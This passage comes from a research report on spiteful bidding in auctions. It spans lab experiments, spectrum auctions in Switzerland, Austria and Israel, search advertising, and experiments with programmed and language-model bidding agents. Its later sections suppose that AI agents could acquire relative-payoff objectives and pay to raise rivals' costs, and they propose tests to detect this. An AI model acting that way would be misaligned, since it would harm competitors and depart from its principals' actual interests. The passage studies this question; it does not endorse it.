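The fitted weight of 0.66 is hard to reconcile with the division task, in which only 12% of participants in the same experiment paid to harm somebody. People may be more willing to harm a competitor than a stranger who has done nothing to them. The fitted weight may also include other motives that raise bids, such as joy of winning. Spite describes all-pay bids better than risk aversion does, but the comparison did not test it against every alternative.

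In first-price auctions, people overbid by about 11.6 on average, but measured spite did not predict how much a person overbid on average. Theory predicts that more spiteful people and more risk-averse people will both raise their bids more steeply as their values increase. More risk-averse people did so, but more spiteful people raised their bids less steeply.

Men also overbid less than women, by about 5 in the first-price auctions and 19 in the all-pay auctions. Overbidding fell as the experiment went on, which suggests that people were correcting some mistakes. The researchers controlled for gender, rivalry, concern for others and dislike of inequality, but they measured spite instead of changing it experimentally, so an unmeasured trait could still affect both the spite scores and the bids.

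### Replacing people with computers

One of the tests Morgan and colleagues proposed was whether people overbid less in first-price auctions when they know their rivals are computers. But simply replacing the human rivals might also change how participants expect their rivals to bid.

The researchers also suggested a stricter test with two treatments. In one, each active bidder would face a participant who must bid half their own value and who keeps any profit. In the other, the rival would be a computer that also bids half its value. Because the two rivals bid identically but only the person can be harmed, spite should lead to higher bids against the person. The paper predicts the opposite for this test, but that contradicts its own model and is probably a slip.

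This test would not entirely isolate spite, because people might enjoy beating a person more than beating a program, which would also raise bids against the passive participant. A second-price auction with known values would separate these motives better. Someone who enjoys winning against people would try to outbid them, while a spiteful person who expects to lose would stop just below the rival's value.

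In a typical laboratory auction, no participant plays the seller and receives the price. If people resent sellers as well as rivals, they might bid less when the seller is a person. According to *Spite vs. risk*, however, Bartling, Gesche and Netzer (2017) found that spite towards the auctioneer did not drive bids. This supports the usual assumption that a spiteful bidder cares about competing bidders but is indifferent to the seller.

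### How much overbidding spite can explain

How much overbidding spite explains depends most on what bidders know. The strongest evidence for spite comes from second-price bidders who know that a rival has a higher value. In Andreoni and colleagues' second auction, 31.6% of these bidders overbid, compared with 13.8% before they had this information. Spite could account for this increase, which is 56% of their overbids, or about 39% after removing the part that indifference might explain. This is a rough estimate from one experiment, and it assumes that none of the original 13.8% overbid out of spite.

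When people know only their own values, spite seems to explain less. Most bids in the same experiment were truthful, even though nearly everyone would overbid in equilibrium with any positive spite weight. Mistakes and joy of winning can explain the other bids without spite. In first-price auctions, risk aversion explains overbidding better than spite does. Overbidding largely disappears when people know their rivals' values, and measured spite doesn't predict who overbids.

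Spite is also concentrated in a minority of people. In Andreoni and colleagues' second-price auctions, 12 of 40 participants (30%) said they had tried to reduce a winner's earnings. The division task in *Spite vs. risk* gives a lower figure of 18%. The 46% who frequently overbid in Nishimura and colleagues' experiment are probably an upper limit, since some of them may have misunderstood the auction or enjoyed winning. The usual model gives everyone the same α, but these proportions suggest that auctions with one spiteful bidder and selfish rivals may be more typical than auctions in which all bidders are equally spiteful.

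Most auction experiments don't show whether people would pay to harm a rival. A losing bidder who knows the winner's value can bid above their own value at almost no risk, so weighted and lexicographic spite predict the same behaviour. When bidders don't know their rivals' values, overbidding risks a loss, and the low rate of overbidding in this case fits lexicographic spite better. But a small spite weight would produce overbids too small to distinguish easily from mistakes.

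The division task separates free from costly harm more clearly. Two-thirds of the people who harmed somebody were willing to pay for it, so costly spite exists. The other third harmed others only when it was free, and they may have had lexicographic spite or a weight below about 0.4. Experimenters could distinguish these cases by letting losing bidders pay a small fee to raise the winner's price, and varying the fee. Someone with lexicographic spite would not pay even one cent, while someone with α = 0.1 would pay up to ten cents to take a dollar from the winner.

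## Spectrum, advertising and other real auctions

In the laboratory, people bid above their values mainly when they know they will lose. Governments have sold mobile-phone spectrum under rules that can make bidders similarly certain of what they will win, and that let bidders with this certainty raise the price a rival pays.

### How a combinatorial clock auction works

Switzerland, Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands and Britain sold spectrum by combinatorial clock auction in 2012 or 2013. The format lets operators bid for packages of frequency blocks, because a block may be worth little to an operator without other blocks.

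The auction begins with clock rounds. The auctioneer announces a price per block in each frequency band, and each bidder names the package it wants at those prices. The price then rises in every band where demand exceeds supply. Bidders can't increase the overall size of their demand from one round to the next. The clock stops when no band has excess demand, but no bidder has won anything yet.

Each bidder then submits a single sealed set of supplementary bids, on as many packages as the rules allow. The seller considers all bids from both stages and chooses the combination with the highest total, accepting at most one bid from each bidder. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, which extends the second-price auction to several items, a winner pays the amount by which its presence reduces the value of the others' accepted bids. A winner's price therefore depends on what its rivals bid for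 packages they didn't get.

The clock rounds also limit the supplementary bids. If a bidder switched from a large package to a smaller one when the extra blocks cost 14, it can bid at most 14 more for the large package than for the small one.

Suppose A and B compete for four identical blocks. Each can use two blocks, worth 30 to it, or four, worth 35. If both bid truthfully, each demands four blocks at prices of 1 and 2 per block. At a price of 3, each switches to two, because the extra two would cost 6 and are worth only 5. The clock stops, and each bids 30 for two blocks and 35 for four. Each wins two blocks and pays 5, because if it had not taken part, the other's winning bid would have been 35 instead of 30.

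Now suppose A keeps demanding four blocks until the price reaches 7, then switches to two. By then B has bid 14 for its two blocks. A bids 30 for two blocks and 43 for four. The winning bids would total 43 if A got all four blocks and at least 30 + 14 = 44 if each bidder got two, so A can't win all four. But B's price is now 43 − 30 = 13, while A still pays 5 for the same two blocks as before.

A's last bid carried no risk, but its earlier bids did. If B had valued two blocks at only 9 and four at 14, it would have quit the clock at a price of 5. A would then have won all four blocks for 14 instead of two for 5, paying an extra 9 for two more blocks worth 5 to it.

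### Why the clock makes harmful bids safer

Janssen and Karamychev (2016), in *Spiteful bidding and gaming in combinatorial clock auctions*, show that truthful bidding is not an equilibrium of the combinatorial clock auction when bidders also want to raise their rivals' costs. They assume that this spite is lexicographic, meaning that bidders put their own surplus first and raise rivals' costs only when doing so doesn't reduce it. The clock rounds limit rivals' bids, so a bidder can work out which of its own bids can't win. In a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction without a clock, rivals' bids have no such limits, and a bid above value always carries some risk of winning.

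*Gaming in Combinatorial Clock Auctions* (Janssen and Karamychev, 2013), a working-paper version, gives an example with three identical bidders and two bands of three blocks each. Each bidder ends the clock rounds demanding one block in each band, and values this package at 40. If all made truthful supplementary bids, each would pay 16.5. The clock rounds limit the supplementary bids, so two bidders can together bid at most 23 more for all the spectrum than for their own small packages. The third can therefore guarantee that it wins its package by bidding 23 for it, which is called its knock-out bid. Once all three have made their knock-out bids, each can safely bid up to the limit on larger packages, and each pays 23.

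Most of this increase comes from bids on three blocks in a single band, a package worth nothing to any of the bidders. If they bid up to the limit only on packages they could use, each would pay 18, which is 5 less.

The result depends on several conditions, including that no bidder makes a supplementary bid for a package smaller than the one it demanded at the end of the clock rounds. Such a bid could combine with a rival's inflated bid, which might then win. Janssen and Karamychev suggest that this may explain why prices were higher than expected in Ireland and the Netherlands in 2012 and rather low in Britain in 2013. Irish and Dutch operators needed a minimum amount of spectrum to keep serving their customers, so small packages were of little use to them, whereas the British auction sold only additional spectrum. But Janssen and Karamychev also report that only 30 of the 277 supplementary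 bids in Britain were for smaller packages, which weakens the explanation.

They also show that a bidder can gain by prolonging the clock rounds, as A did, to relax the limit on its later bids. In a model published in 2016, Levin and Skrzypacz found instead that two spiteful bidders would reduce their demand during the clock rounds. Janssen and Kasberger (2019) write in *On the clock of the combinatorial clock auction* that this model lets bidders exceed the limits that the real rules impose.

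Janssen and Kasberger keep the limits and analyse both stages together, for two bidders who share a divisible good. They find that no equilibrium can both give each bidder the efficient share and fully reveal the bidders' values during the clock rounds. Strong bidders imitate weaker ones, because revealing their strength would let a rival know how far it could safely push up the price.

The outcome can still be efficient if the bidders are not too uncertain about each other. In one efficient equilibrium, both demand the whole supply at first, then suddenly drop to their true demand, and the clock stops. The bidders then learn nothing from the clock rounds, which were meant to help them discover prices. If uncertainty is large enough, every equilibrium is inefficient, because some strong bidders reduce their demand to hide their strength and can then no longer bid their full values for larger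 shares. The same auction without the clock rounds always has an efficient equilibrium.

### Switzerland, Austria and Israel

In Switzerland's 2012 spectrum auction, Sunrise, then the country's second-largest operator, paid 34% more than the market leader, Swisscom, for much less spectrum. The first three columns of figures below come from *Resultate der Auktion aller Mobilfunkfrequenzen in der Schweiz* (2012), published by the Swiss regulator, ComCom. The last column is the sum of the minimum prices the regulator had set for the blocks in each package. Prices are in millions of Swiss francs.

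| Operator | Spectrum won | Of which below 1 GHz | Price paid | Cost at minimum prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 160 MHz | 30 MHz | 155 | 154 |
| Sunrise | 160 MHz | 50 MHz | 482 | about 190 |
| Swisscom | 255 MHz | 50 MHz | 360 | about 260 |

Orange paid almost exactly the minimum, Swisscom about 1.4 times the minimum and Sunrise about 2.5 times. ComCom had expected its pricing rule to encourage bidders to reveal what they were willing to pay instead of bidding strategically.

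Ordinary competition could still have produced unequal bills. ComCom limited each operator to 50 MHz below 1 GHz, where signals travel furthest, and both Sunrise and Swisscom reached that limit. Neither could have taken Orange's low-frequency blocks if Orange hadn't bid, so Orange displaced little demand there. The limits don't explain why Sunrise paid more than Swisscom, which depends on how much the two of them and Orange bid for larger packages. ComCom's results list only what the winners got and paid. Sunrise doesn't seem to have felt cheated at the time, since Swissinfo reported that all three operators said they were satisfied.

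Austria offers better evidence, because its regulator, RTR, also described the losing bids. The 2013 sale raised €2.01 billion from three operators. According to RTR's press release *Result of the 2013 multiband auction driven by consistently offensive bidding strategy* (2013), revenue was only about €770 million after the 72 clock rounds. The operators then submitted more than 4,000 supplementary bids. Over 65% of these were for the largest permitted packages, each covering about half the spectrum, and these bids came close to their limits. RTR calculated that the auction would have raised about €1 billion without the bids for very large packages.

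A truthful operator also bids for larger packages if it values them, and those bids also raise the other operators' prices, so the other €1 billion is not a measure of spite. In Janssen and Karamychev's example, each bidder would pay 5 if nobody made supplementary bids. Truthful supplementary bids raise that price by 11.5, and harmful ones raise it by another 6.5.

Truthful bidders can also bid close to the limit. In the four-block example, they bid 5 more for four blocks than for two, when the limit was 6, because they had given up the larger package as soon as it became too expensive. This explanation applies only to packages that an operator demanded shortly before cutting back, or to very similar ones. The three Austrian operators made 216 bids in the clock rounds and more than 2,600 supplementary bids on the largest packages, so they had not bid on most of those packages before. It seems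 unlikely that they valued so many new combinations at almost exactly the limit.

The operators also paid similar prices per MHz, unlike those in Switzerland. The payments in RTR's *Multiband Auction 800/900/1800 MHz (2013)* come to €7.4 million per MHz for A1 Telekom, €7.3 million for T-Mobile and €6.6 million for Hutchison. Total payments were about the same as at the final clock prices, which Janssen and Kasberger take as a clear sign of aggressive bidding. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves pricing, operators who value each additional block less than the one before should pay less than the final clock price on average.

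The Israeli case is weaker evidence. Cellcom blamed its high bill in 2020 on rivals who had chosen to hurt it, and Aradhye and colleagues add that it paid 80% more than a third group, Partner, whose bundle was no better. Cellcom had objected to the auction's design during the sale. Its appeal failed, but a court can uphold an auction in which bidders harmed one another within the rules, so the ruling doesn't show that its rivals bid truthfully.

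### Other reasons for the same bids

Two of the Austrian operators also went to court, and the Administrative Court upheld the result in December 2014. Critics of the auction argued that fear of being left without spectrum had driven up the bids. A single operator could buy half the spectrum, so two could have bought all of it and left the third with nothing. The regulator, RTR, replied in *Multiband Auction 2013* (2014) that operators could control this risk. By round 58, all three had cut their demand enough to leave room for one another, and each could then protect itself by raising its bid on its final clock package.

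RTR also pointed out that a high bid on a large package doesn't protect the bidder from losing. In the four-block example, B loses its two blocks only if A's bid for four exceeds A's bid for two by more than B has bid for its own two. B can prevent this by raising its bid for two blocks, but not by raising its bid for four. Fear of losing therefore explains high bids on the packages that operators expected to win, which didn't raise anyone else's price. It doesn't explain the high bids on large packages that raised rivals' prices, unless the operators misunderstood the rules. RTR suggests they could easily have done so, because people had repeatedly argued that bidders needed to threaten others to protect themselves. RTR was defending its own auction, but anyone can check its argument from the pricing rule.

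Another possible motive is foreclosure, or bidding to drive a competitor out of the market. An operator that expected higher profits in a market with two operators would bid more for half the spectrum, even if it didn't want to raise what its rivals paid. RTR considers this unlikely. Two operators would have had to demand the maximum until the end of the clock rounds, but the three operators first reduced their demand in rounds 1, 3 and 12. An operator that won nothing would also still have held 17% to 19% of the country's paired mobile spectrum in 2019 under earlier licences. These facts count against a sustained plan to exclude a rival, but they don't rule out supplementary bids that included the value of a two-operator market in case a competitor made a mistake.

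Budget limits can produce unequal bills without any harmful intent. Suppose B in the four-block example can't bid more than 30 for any package. It bids 30 for two blocks and 30 for four, so A pays nothing for its two blocks while B still pays 5. The difference arises entirely because B held back its bids. A bid truthfully, though it may look like an aggressive rival. The same could have happened to Sunrise. Cellcom's statement that it had chosen not to hurt the others also fits this pattern, if its auction set prices in a similar way. Janssen and Karamychev note that a firm with a limited budget may still bid above it on packages it expects not to win, so a bid far above an operator's budget needn't be a mistake. *Budget Constraints in Combinatorial Clock Auctions*, a related paper, acknowledges that direct evidence of budget limits is hard to obtain.

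Even if an operator did bid to raise its rivals' bills, the bids don't show why. Besides the commercial motives discussed earlier, it may have had an internal one. Janssen and Karamychev suggest that senior managers can't easily judge what spectrum is worth, so they compare their bidding team's result with what competitors paid. The team then has a relative-payoff objective even if the firm's owners care only about profit. Professional advisers do consider relative results. In a report for Telefónica UK, consultants at NERA, who had advised bidders in more than ten such auctions, described circumstances in which tactical bids could improve a bidder's "absolute or relative outcomes". They had an interest in showing that bidding is complicated, but they also had direct experience of how operators decide.

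RTR's analysis comes closest to separating the motives in a real sale, because it compares the order in which operators reduced their demand with what each explanation would predict. This comparison can test for exclusion and fear of losing, but it can't show whether the operators valued the large packages at what they bid. Bids on packages with no plausible use, such as three blocks in a single band in Janssen and Karamychev's example, would be the most informative, because neither value nor self-protection could explain them. An engineer's estimate of what each package could do for an operator's network would help to identify such bids.

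### Search advertising

Search engines have sold advertising positions under a pricing rule that gives advertisers a similar opportunity. In its simplest form, the highest bidder gets the top position, the next gets the second, and each pays the next bid down for each click. Suppose A, B and C bid €10, €6 and €1 for two positions. A pays €6 a click and B pays €1. If B raises its bid to €9.99, it keeps the same position at the same price, but A's price rises to €9.99.

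This carries some risk for B, because A can retaliate by cutting its own bid to €9.98. A then takes the second position for €1 a click, and B gets the top position but pays €9.98 a click. The supplementary round of a spectrum auction is sealed and happens once, but advertisers can change their bids repeatedly, so B's bid is safe only until A reacts.

According to Aradhye and colleagues, Zhou and Lukose (2007) showed that an auction with such "vindictive" bidders may have no pure-strategy equilibrium, meaning no set of fixed bids that every bidder would want to keep. For example, suppose there are three positions, and each winner wants to raise the price paid by the advertiser above it. The second then bids just below the first, and the third just below the second, for instance €5.00, €4.99 and €4.98. The top two positions now cost almost the same per click, but the top one brings more clicks.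 If a click is worth more than €5 to the second advertiser, it does better by outbidding the first. If a click is worth less than the price, it does better by dropping to the third position, whose price depends on a lower bid from outside the three. Some advertiser always wants to change its bid, so the bids never settle.

Such bids would be as hard to interpret as the Austrian ones. An advertiser may bid a cent below its rival to hurt it, to take the top position when the rival's daily budget runs out, or because its software is testing the price of the next position. A bid that follows the rival's up and down, even when the top position would be unprofitable, would be better evidence of spite than closeness alone.

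### Whether other pricing rules prevent it

In 2014 Britain's regulator, Ofcom, named "risk-free bids" as a problem with the combinatorial clock auction because it was concerned about operators driving up one another's prices, Janssen and Kasberger report. Switzerland later sold its 5G frequencies by a clock auction, according to Telecompaper's *Switzerland awards 5G frequencies after eight days of bidding*. In a plain clock auction, winners normally pay the final clock price for each block. An operator can still push up the price by demanding more than it needs, but it pays the higher price on its own blocks too, so a bidder with lexicographic spite would usually refrain.

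Exchanges that sell display advertising, such as banners on websites, largely moved from second-price to first-price rules in the late 2010s. Under first-price rules, a losing bid doesn't set the price, so a bidder can't use one to directly raise what a rival pays in the same auction. Spite can still raise prices, though less than under second-price rules, because an advertiser may bid more to keep a competitor from getting an advertisement cheaply.

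Bidders can also harm a rival indirectly when auctions are repeated. If A learns from many auctions that B usually bids €5, A has to keep bidding more than €5 to win. B can therefore raise A's costs over time by bidding €5 for advertisements worth €4 to B, but B loses €1 whenever A bids less than €5. Because of this risk, the strategy would appeal more to advertisers with weighted spite than to those with lexicographic spite.

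Paying one's own bid doesn't always introduce that risk when several items are for sale. *The Combinatorial Multi-Round Ascending Auction* (2022) analyses a package auction with a rising clock in which winners pay what they bid. A weaker bidder that knows its rival is stronger, and knows the rival's strategy, can choose among equally profitable bids the one that makes the rival pay more. The weaker bidder has to stop at a certain price, because if it kept bidding it might win a share it doesn't want at that price.

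## How AI agents bid and trade in experiments

Researchers who run auctions between software agents know what each agent bids and how much the item is worth to it, and they choose the agents' instructions or write their objectives. A regulator can see an operator's bids in a spectrum auction but not how much the operator values the spectrum.

### Agents programmed to be antisocial

Sharma and Sandholm date the game-theoretic study of spiteful bidding to a 2001 paper by the computer scientists Brandt and Weiß, who studied programs that compete for tasks in repeated second-price auctions. Brandt and Weiß gave each program a "derogation rate", the share of weight it puts on its rivals' losses rather than its own profit. A rate of 1/2 corresponds to α = 1.

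Aradhye and colleagues note that repeated auctions can let bidders infer one another's values. Suppose A and B bid repeatedly for the same kind of item, which is worth 40 to A and 60 to B, and B always bids 60. A learns only whether it has won and, if so, what it must pay. A first bids 40 and loses, then raises its bid a little each time until it wins with a bid of 61. It pays 60, which is 20 more than the item is worth to it, but it now knows B's bid. From then on A bids 59, which cuts B's surplus from 20 to 1 in every sale.

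With α = 1, A's utility doesn't fall even in the auction it wins, because B also misses a surplus of 20. With α = 0.1, A needs about ten later sales to make up for its loss on the purchase. The method works only while B keeps bidding 60. Once B earns just 1 per sale, it gives up almost nothing by cutting its bid to 45. A then wins at a price of 45 and loses 5.

In 2005 Garg, Grosu and Chaudhary, in *An Antisocial Strategy for Scheduling Mechanisms*, adapted this approach to computers that bid for processing jobs. The lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid, so an antisocial machine reduces the winner's payment by bidding below its own cost. Jobs differ in size, but each machine's running time is proportional to job size, so a machine that discovers its rival's cost for one job can calculate it for the next. The antisocial machine lowers its bid step by step until it wins, then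 raises it to a level between the rival's cost and its own. A third machine whose cost lies between theirs can limit the harm, because its bid may already set the payment.

These programs need very little information to bid spitefully. They don't show how an agent might become spiteful, because the researchers wrote spite into the objective.

### Contests between trading agents

Competitions between trading programs could produce relative-payoff objectives even when they aren't designed to study spite, because an entrant can rise in the ranking by lowering the scores of others. Vetsikas and Jennings report that entrants in the Trading Agent Competition bid high for scarce goods that they needed to make a profit. They attribute this partly to the value of the goods and partly to a desire to outperform the other entrants. They also cite an earlier study that considered competition the main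 reason the most successful strategies were aggressive. But a selfish entrant could also bid high for a good that completes a profitable sale, so these observations don't separate the two causes.

Vetsikas and Jennings also simulated auctions between bidders with different spite weights. They concluded that in a contest, trying to beat the competition works better than pure self-interest, and that the most successful bidders use the weight best suited to beating their particular opponents.

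Blocking a rival isn't always spiteful, though it can look that way. *Strategic Interactions in the TAC 2003 Supply Chain Tournament*, by Estelle, Vorobeychik and colleagues, describes a contest in which programs ran competing manufacturers. Early rounds suggested that the entrants would rush to buy components at the start, leaving them all unprofitable. The researchers' own agent, Deep Maize, used a pre-emptive strategy to neutralise the others' aggressive buying. This raised both its own profit and the profits of the field as a whole.

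A contest's rules may also give a developer a different objective from its agent's. In ANAC's *Supply Chain Management League*, each agent manages a factory and is meant to maximise its own profit. But the organisers have published a leaderboard comparing entrants, so a developer may prefer an agent that earns slightly less if it lowers its rivals' profits by more.

### Learning algorithms rewarded for their own profit

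Algorithms that learn from their own profits can end up doing the opposite of what spite would predict. *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021) uses theory and simulations to study programs that keep a weight on each possible bid and increase the weights of bids that would have earned more. Two such programs, one with a value of 1 and the other with a value of 0.5, compete in repeated second-price auctions. After an initial phase, the higher-value program always wins, and its bids spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The lower-value program's bids spread over the whole range from 0 to 0.5.

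Every losing bid earns the weaker program nothing, so it has no reason to prefer one to another. Its bids drift below its value, and the winner pays about 0.27 on average instead of the 0.5 it would pay if both bid truthfully. With any positive spite weight, the weaker program would always prefer a higher losing bid, though the study didn't test this. The result is still a useful baseline, because learning agents that bid up to their rivals' values instead of drifting below their own are probably being rewarded for something other than their own profit.

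### Language models compared with people

Language models can bid without training on auctions, because researchers can describe the rules in words. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024, revised September 2026) tested five models this way. In the private-value auctions, three copies of the same model competed for an item, and each copy had a value for it between $0 and $49. The researchers told each copy that it had only one chance to bid and that its top priority was to "place a bid that maximizes your expected profit".

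The researchers compared the bids with human results that they reconstructed from published statistics. The table gives the average error for independent values, as a percentage of the average equilibrium bid. The last column excludes bids within 2% of the bidder's value, except in the human data, which use the original study's categories.

| Bidder | Error, first-price | Error, second-price | Direction of second-price errors |
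|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24.8% | 5.6% | About 92% overbids |
| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 8.7% | 81% underbids |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1% | 9.7% | About two-thirds overbids |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1% | 3.0% | All underbids |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1% | 0.2% | Only one error |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2% | 54.9% | 94% underbids |

The three large models that don't reason at length before answering (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash) do worse in the same auction formats as people. They make larger errors in first-price auctions than in second-price auctions, and rising-price clocks reduce their errors wherever there are enough data to tell. Llama-3-8B, a small model, makes larger errors in second-price auctions than in first-price auctions. GPT-5-mini, which does reason at length, makes too few errors in private-value auctions for a comparison between formats to mean much.

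This similarity isn't evidence of spite, because most of these models tend to underbid, whereas people tend to overbid. When bidders' values were correlated, GPT-4o's average error fell from 10.7% in sealed second-price auctions to 0.8% in open clock auctions. But 92% of its sealed-bid errors were underbids. Morgan and colleagues had used spite to explain why people overbid less in English auctions. GPT-4o's results show that a bidder can also become more accurate in open auctions without a tendency to overbid.

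Claude 3.5 Haiku was the only model to mostly overbid in the second-price auction with independent values. But when values were correlated, 70% of its errors were underbids, although a spiteful bidder should overbid there too. Shah and colleagues also simulated an eBay-style market, in which language-model bidders placed 63% of decisive bids in the last period when the auction had a fixed end, but only 7% when late bids extended it. Both spiteful bidders and selfish bidders who want a low price have reason to bid late, because it leaves rivals no time to respond.

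By October 2026 most of these models were old. The versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash date from August 2024 to February 2025, and GPT-5-mini from August 2025. There is also less evidence than the number of bids suggests. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet set reserve prices as sellers. These sellers had no competitors, so the experiment did not test spite. It gave 40 copies of each model different demographic profiles, but the standard deviation of the reserve prices was only about 8 to 12, compared with 23 for people. A minority of people seems to account for most human spite, and 40 copies of one model are less likely to include such a minority. Testing more models would therefore be more informative than collecting more bids from each.

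### Why the models underbid

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, studied the causes of these errors more closely. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B in second-price auctions with three bidders, and asked each bidder to write a short plan before bidding. All four models bid below their values on average, by between $0.50 (Claude) and $5.30 (Gemma). In an ascending clock auction, the average shortfall was between $0.10 and $1.20.

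The most common plan was to "bid just below my value to keep a profit margin". This makes sense in a first-price auction but not in a second-price one. In 7,469 of the 14,073 plans for sealed second-price auctions, the agent said it would bid below its value, and in 1,797 it said it would bid above it. The agents' bids usually matched their plans, but the plans may not reveal how the agents chose those bids.

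GPT-4o followed much the same bidding rule whatever the winner had to pay. The table compares its average bids with the equilibrium bids of three selfish, risk-neutral bidders.

| Winner pays | Equilibrium bid, as a multiple of value | GPT-4o's average bid, as a multiple of value | Plans that mention bidding below value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest bid | 0.67 | 0.82 | 66% |
| Second-highest bid | 1.00 | 0.88 | 68% |
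| Third-highest bid | 2.00 | 0.88 | 60% |

A habit of bidding slightly below value accounts for all three results, while spite and risk aversion can't explain them. Three equally spiteful bidders would need an α of about 1.3 to bid 0.82 times their values in the first-price auction. With that α, they would bid about $9 above their values on average in the second-price auction, but GPT-4o bid below its values. Risk aversion would leave second-price bids equal to value.

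Explaining the rules reduced the models' errors. When Zhu and colleagues told the models, "Your bid determines IF you win, not WHAT you pay", the average error fell from $3.20 to $1.95. Describing what happens after a win and after a loss reduced it to $1.29. Neither effect is statistically significant in a stricter test that treats each of the four model families as a single observation, but each explanation reduced the error in all four. Asking the models to think about their opponents' bids increased the average error from $3.16 to $3.93.

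Some models planned to overbid, and their stated reasons suggest another mistake. GPT-4o, for example, bid $14.50 for an item worth $14 "to increase chances of winning while minimizing potential loss". Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote such aggressive plans more often than the other models. The researchers scored the plans for eighteen features, including fear of overpaying and speculation about opponents, but not for a wish to reduce a rival's profit. The plans therefore can't show how often models had that wish, and the direction of the bids is better evidence.

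Zhu and colleagues also tested newer models, which made much smaller errors. With the standard description, the average error of GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash was only $0.03. Even if all these errors had been overbids, a shared spite weight of about 0.001 would be enough to produce them. But when the researchers described the winner's payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5 often mistakenly calculated the equilibrium for a first-price auction, and its average error rose from zero to $8.70.

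These results are evidence against weighted spite in models prompted to seek profit. They are weak evidence either way about lexicographic spite, because bidders with that kind of spite would also bid truthfully when they don't know one another's values. In the human experiments, the clearest signs of spite appeared after losing bidders learned that a rival had a higher value. Neither Shah and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues gave the models this information in their sealed-bid tests.

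### Lowering bids together

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had Gemini Pro agents (version unspecified) bid for shares of a resource. The agents could see one another's past behaviour and respond to it. Each agent paid its bid and received a fraction of the resource equal to its fraction of the total bids, so the payoffs were the same as in a lottery contest.

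With two agents and a resource worth 2 to each, selfish agents should each bid 0.5 and earn 0.5, while agents with α = 1 should each bid 1 and earn nothing. When prompted to maximise their profit in the current round only, the agents settled at the selfish equilibrium.

In another prompt, the agents were told to maximise their total profit over ten rounds. They were also told that both would earn more if both lowered their bids, and were advised to bid low, match low bids and punish exploitation. Under this prompt, the agents moved close to the outcome with the highest joint payoff. In one round, the first agent bid 0.1 and the second bid 0.2, for profits of 0.57 and 1.13. The first agent then kept its bid at 0.1, noting that it was earning more than at the start.

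An agent with a relative-payoff objective would not have accepted being so far behind. If it expected its rival to bid 0.2 again, it would have bid about 0.69 to maximise its lead in that round. Even a selfish agent that cared only about the current round would have bid about 0.43. The first agent's patience makes sense as a way to earn more over ten rounds, but it was also following the prompt's advice.

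Yao and colleagues report that agents generally tend to cooperate when they play several rounds and know that both can gain. But the prompt's advice to cooperate seemed important in their own comparison. When they prompted the agents to seek high total profit without recommending cooperation, the agents changed their actions slowly and the results depended on where they started.

They also fitted a formula in which each agent adds a multiple of the others' payoffs to its own. A negative multiple would correspond to spite. The multiple can fall when a rival exploits the agent, but their equation for how it changes keeps it at zero or above, so the formula could not have detected spite even if some agents had shown it.

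### How an agent could acquire a relative-payoff objective

A person could tell an agent to finish ahead of its competitors. Researchers have shown that explicit spite works in programmed agents, and that instructions can greatly change how language models bid. For example, when Zhu and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Haiku to be risk-seeking, it bid an average of $8.40 above its value, although a taste for risk is no reason to overbid in a second-price auction. An instruction to beat a rival would probably change bids too, but none of these language-model experiments tried one. A higher bid also wouldn't prove that the model understood how to harm its rival. A model that wrongly assumes that winning the auction means beating its competitor might overpay for the item and leave the competitor better off.

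An experiment could distinguish these cases by telling an agent with a value of 40 that its rival's value is 70 and that the rival will bid truthfully. An agent that confuses winning with success would bid more than 70, while one that understands how to reduce the rival's profit would bid just below 70. The experimenter would also need to test the same agent when it is told to maximise its own profit, because any bid below 70 earns it nothing and it may choose among them arbitrarily.

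Rankings could have the same effect as an instruction if an agent sees them and treats its position as the goal. They could also work through developers, who adjust or replace agents that rank badly. The evidence comes mainly from the Trading Agent Competition, where entrants had a reason to care about rank and bid aggressively. It is weak because nobody in that account ran the same agents with and without a ranking.

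Competitive training could produce spiteful behaviour even if the objective doesn't mention rivals. Whether it does depends on how training compares agents. In the quantity-setting duopoly described earlier, a firm that raises its output from 1/3 to 1/2 earns less than before but more than its rival. A process that keeps the more profitable agent in each market would therefore select the aggressive one. If developers instead test each candidate separately against the same rival, which produces 1/3, the aggressive candidate scores lower than one that also produces 1/3, so the process favours selfish behaviour.

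Schaffer's finite-population theory supports this distinction, but it concerns selection among firms and animals. The experiments with learning algorithms and language models described here did not train agents by rewarding them for outperforming a competitor in the same market. Training an agent against copies of itself isn't enough to create spite. The regret-minimising programs learned by competing with each other, but each learned from its own profit, and the weaker one drifted towards lower bids.

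An agent could also get this objective from the person or firm it represents. A manager whose bonus depends on beating a competitor has a reason to give a bidding agent the same goal. Economists have studied such contracts, and spectrum auctions provide some indirect evidence that firms compare their results with their competitors'. The experiments with artificial bidders do not test whether managers pass these incentives on to AI agents.

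Even a firm that cares only about profit may want its agent to harm a competitor in the kind of closed market that Brandt and colleagues describe. An agent that plans far enough ahead could discover this advantage without any instruction about relative payoff. Researchers could test for this motive by varying whether the agent will meet the same competitor again. If the agent raises the competitor's costs in early rounds but stops in the last one, it is probably pursuing future profit. If it still spends money to harm the competitor when no later sale can recover that money, its objective probably includes the competitor's loss itself.

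## Predictions for markets of AI agents that maximise relative payoff

An AI agent that maximises its own profit minus its rivals' should follow the same bidding formulas as any other bidder with that objective. The theory therefore makes definite predictions about markets of such agents, provided the agents bid well enough to reach an equilibrium.

### The number of bidders

The figures in the table are calculated from Morgan and colleagues' revenue formulas, not measured. They are for auctions in which every bidder has α = 1 and values are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and they compare each auction with one among selfish bidders.

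| Bidders | Second-price revenue | Second-price joint profit | First-price revenue | First-price joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +67% | −67% | +33% | −33% |
| 3 | +33% | −67% | +20% | −40% |
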